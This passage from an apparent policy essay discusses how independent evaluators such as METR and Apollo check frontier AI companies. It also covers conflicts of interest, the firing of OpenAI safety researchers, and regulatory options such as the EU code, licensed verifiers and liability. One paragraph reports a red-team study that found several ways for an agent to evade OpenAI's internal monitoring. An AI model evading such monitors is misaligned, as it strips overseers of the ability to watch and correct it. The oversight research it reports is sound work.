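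METR's donations partly address the point about money. $71 million would pay about 175 people $400,000 each for a year if METR spent it on nothing else, although METR couldn't match the tens of millions that companies offer their best engineers. But donations don't remove personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

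METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because a staff survey had too few people and badly framed questions. METR's November review was also unwelcome news for Anthropic, which was two weeks from its stock market listing. The reviews are good evidence that METR will publish criticism, but neither required Anthropic to delay a product. Anthropic might react differently if an evaluator called a model too dangerous to release.

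METR's access to OpenAI has also led to at least one useful change. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described three weeks of tests by two researchers, one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

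Contracts or laws can slow the revolving door between regulators and companies. OpenAI's terms include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and American law generally makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. A longer wait would better protect independence but make the job harder to fill, particularly because many people who understand frontier models would want to work for a frontier company later.

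Supervisors may not use the legal powers they have. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. The Fed's own review the following month found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix those weaknesses quickly. Karpf is right that evaluators need legal backing, but they also need bosses who will act on their findings.

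### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which problems to ask about. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

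All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Someone can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce a rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. Whatever happened, colleagues who watched three people lose their jobs may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything a manager hasn't approved.

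Under the November agreements, OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak freely to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This protects secrets, but it also reveals to OpenAI who wanted to talk. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found these conditions unacceptable.

California law wouldn't necessarily protect such a conversation either. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. Legislators could add accredited evaluators and still let companies punish staff who leak secrets to competitors.

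### Three ways to put law behind the checks

A government could enforce a code that companies help to write, license private firms to inspect developers, or let injured people sue.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators today | The company and the evaluator, by contract | The evaluator, within the agreed access | Nobody, though bad publicity may hurt |
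| EU code of practice | Independent experts, then each company for its own framework | The company, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government sets goals, and verifiers write the details | The verifier | The verifier can refuse approval, and the government can revoke its licence |
| Liability | Legislators and courts | The injured person's lawyers | A court |

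Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Most of the large Western developers, including Amazon and Mistral, signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. Signatories with the most powerful models have to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents. They usually have to arrange outside evaluation too.

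Meta must comply with the AI Act even though it refused to sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

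This is the closest existing arrangement to enforced self-regulation, and it includes much of Ayres and Braithwaite's scale of penalties. But each company still proposes how much risk is acceptable and can release a model without the AI Office's prior approval. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar criticism of the Act itself, that it leaves private actors to define the most important risks. Whether the Commission challenges overly lenient frameworks will matter more than how many companies have signed.

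Gillian Hadfield, one of California's outside advisers in 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed **licensed private verifiers** in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a goal, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident, and license private firms to work out how to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these firms. The firms could pay staff more than a government agency could, and update their methods faster.

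If companies can choose their verifier, though, they may choose the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licences of verifiers that are too lenient, so officials would still need enough expertise to identify them. The Gujarat results suggest that the government should also assign the verifiers, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests.

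California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification that would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This protection would encourage companies to join, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know much more about their risks than officials do, because the government doesn't have to choose the precautions, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to use what it knows. Regulation has the advantage when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

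Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the company is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk, the public would want it, but a company thinking only of money would not take it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, if any insurer would offer that much cover.

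For smaller accidents, liability could work well. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties.

Lawsuits can also uncover what embedded evaluators can't publish. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, for instance about safety warnings that managers dismissed. Companies know this and often settle before trial, on terms that keep the documents secret.
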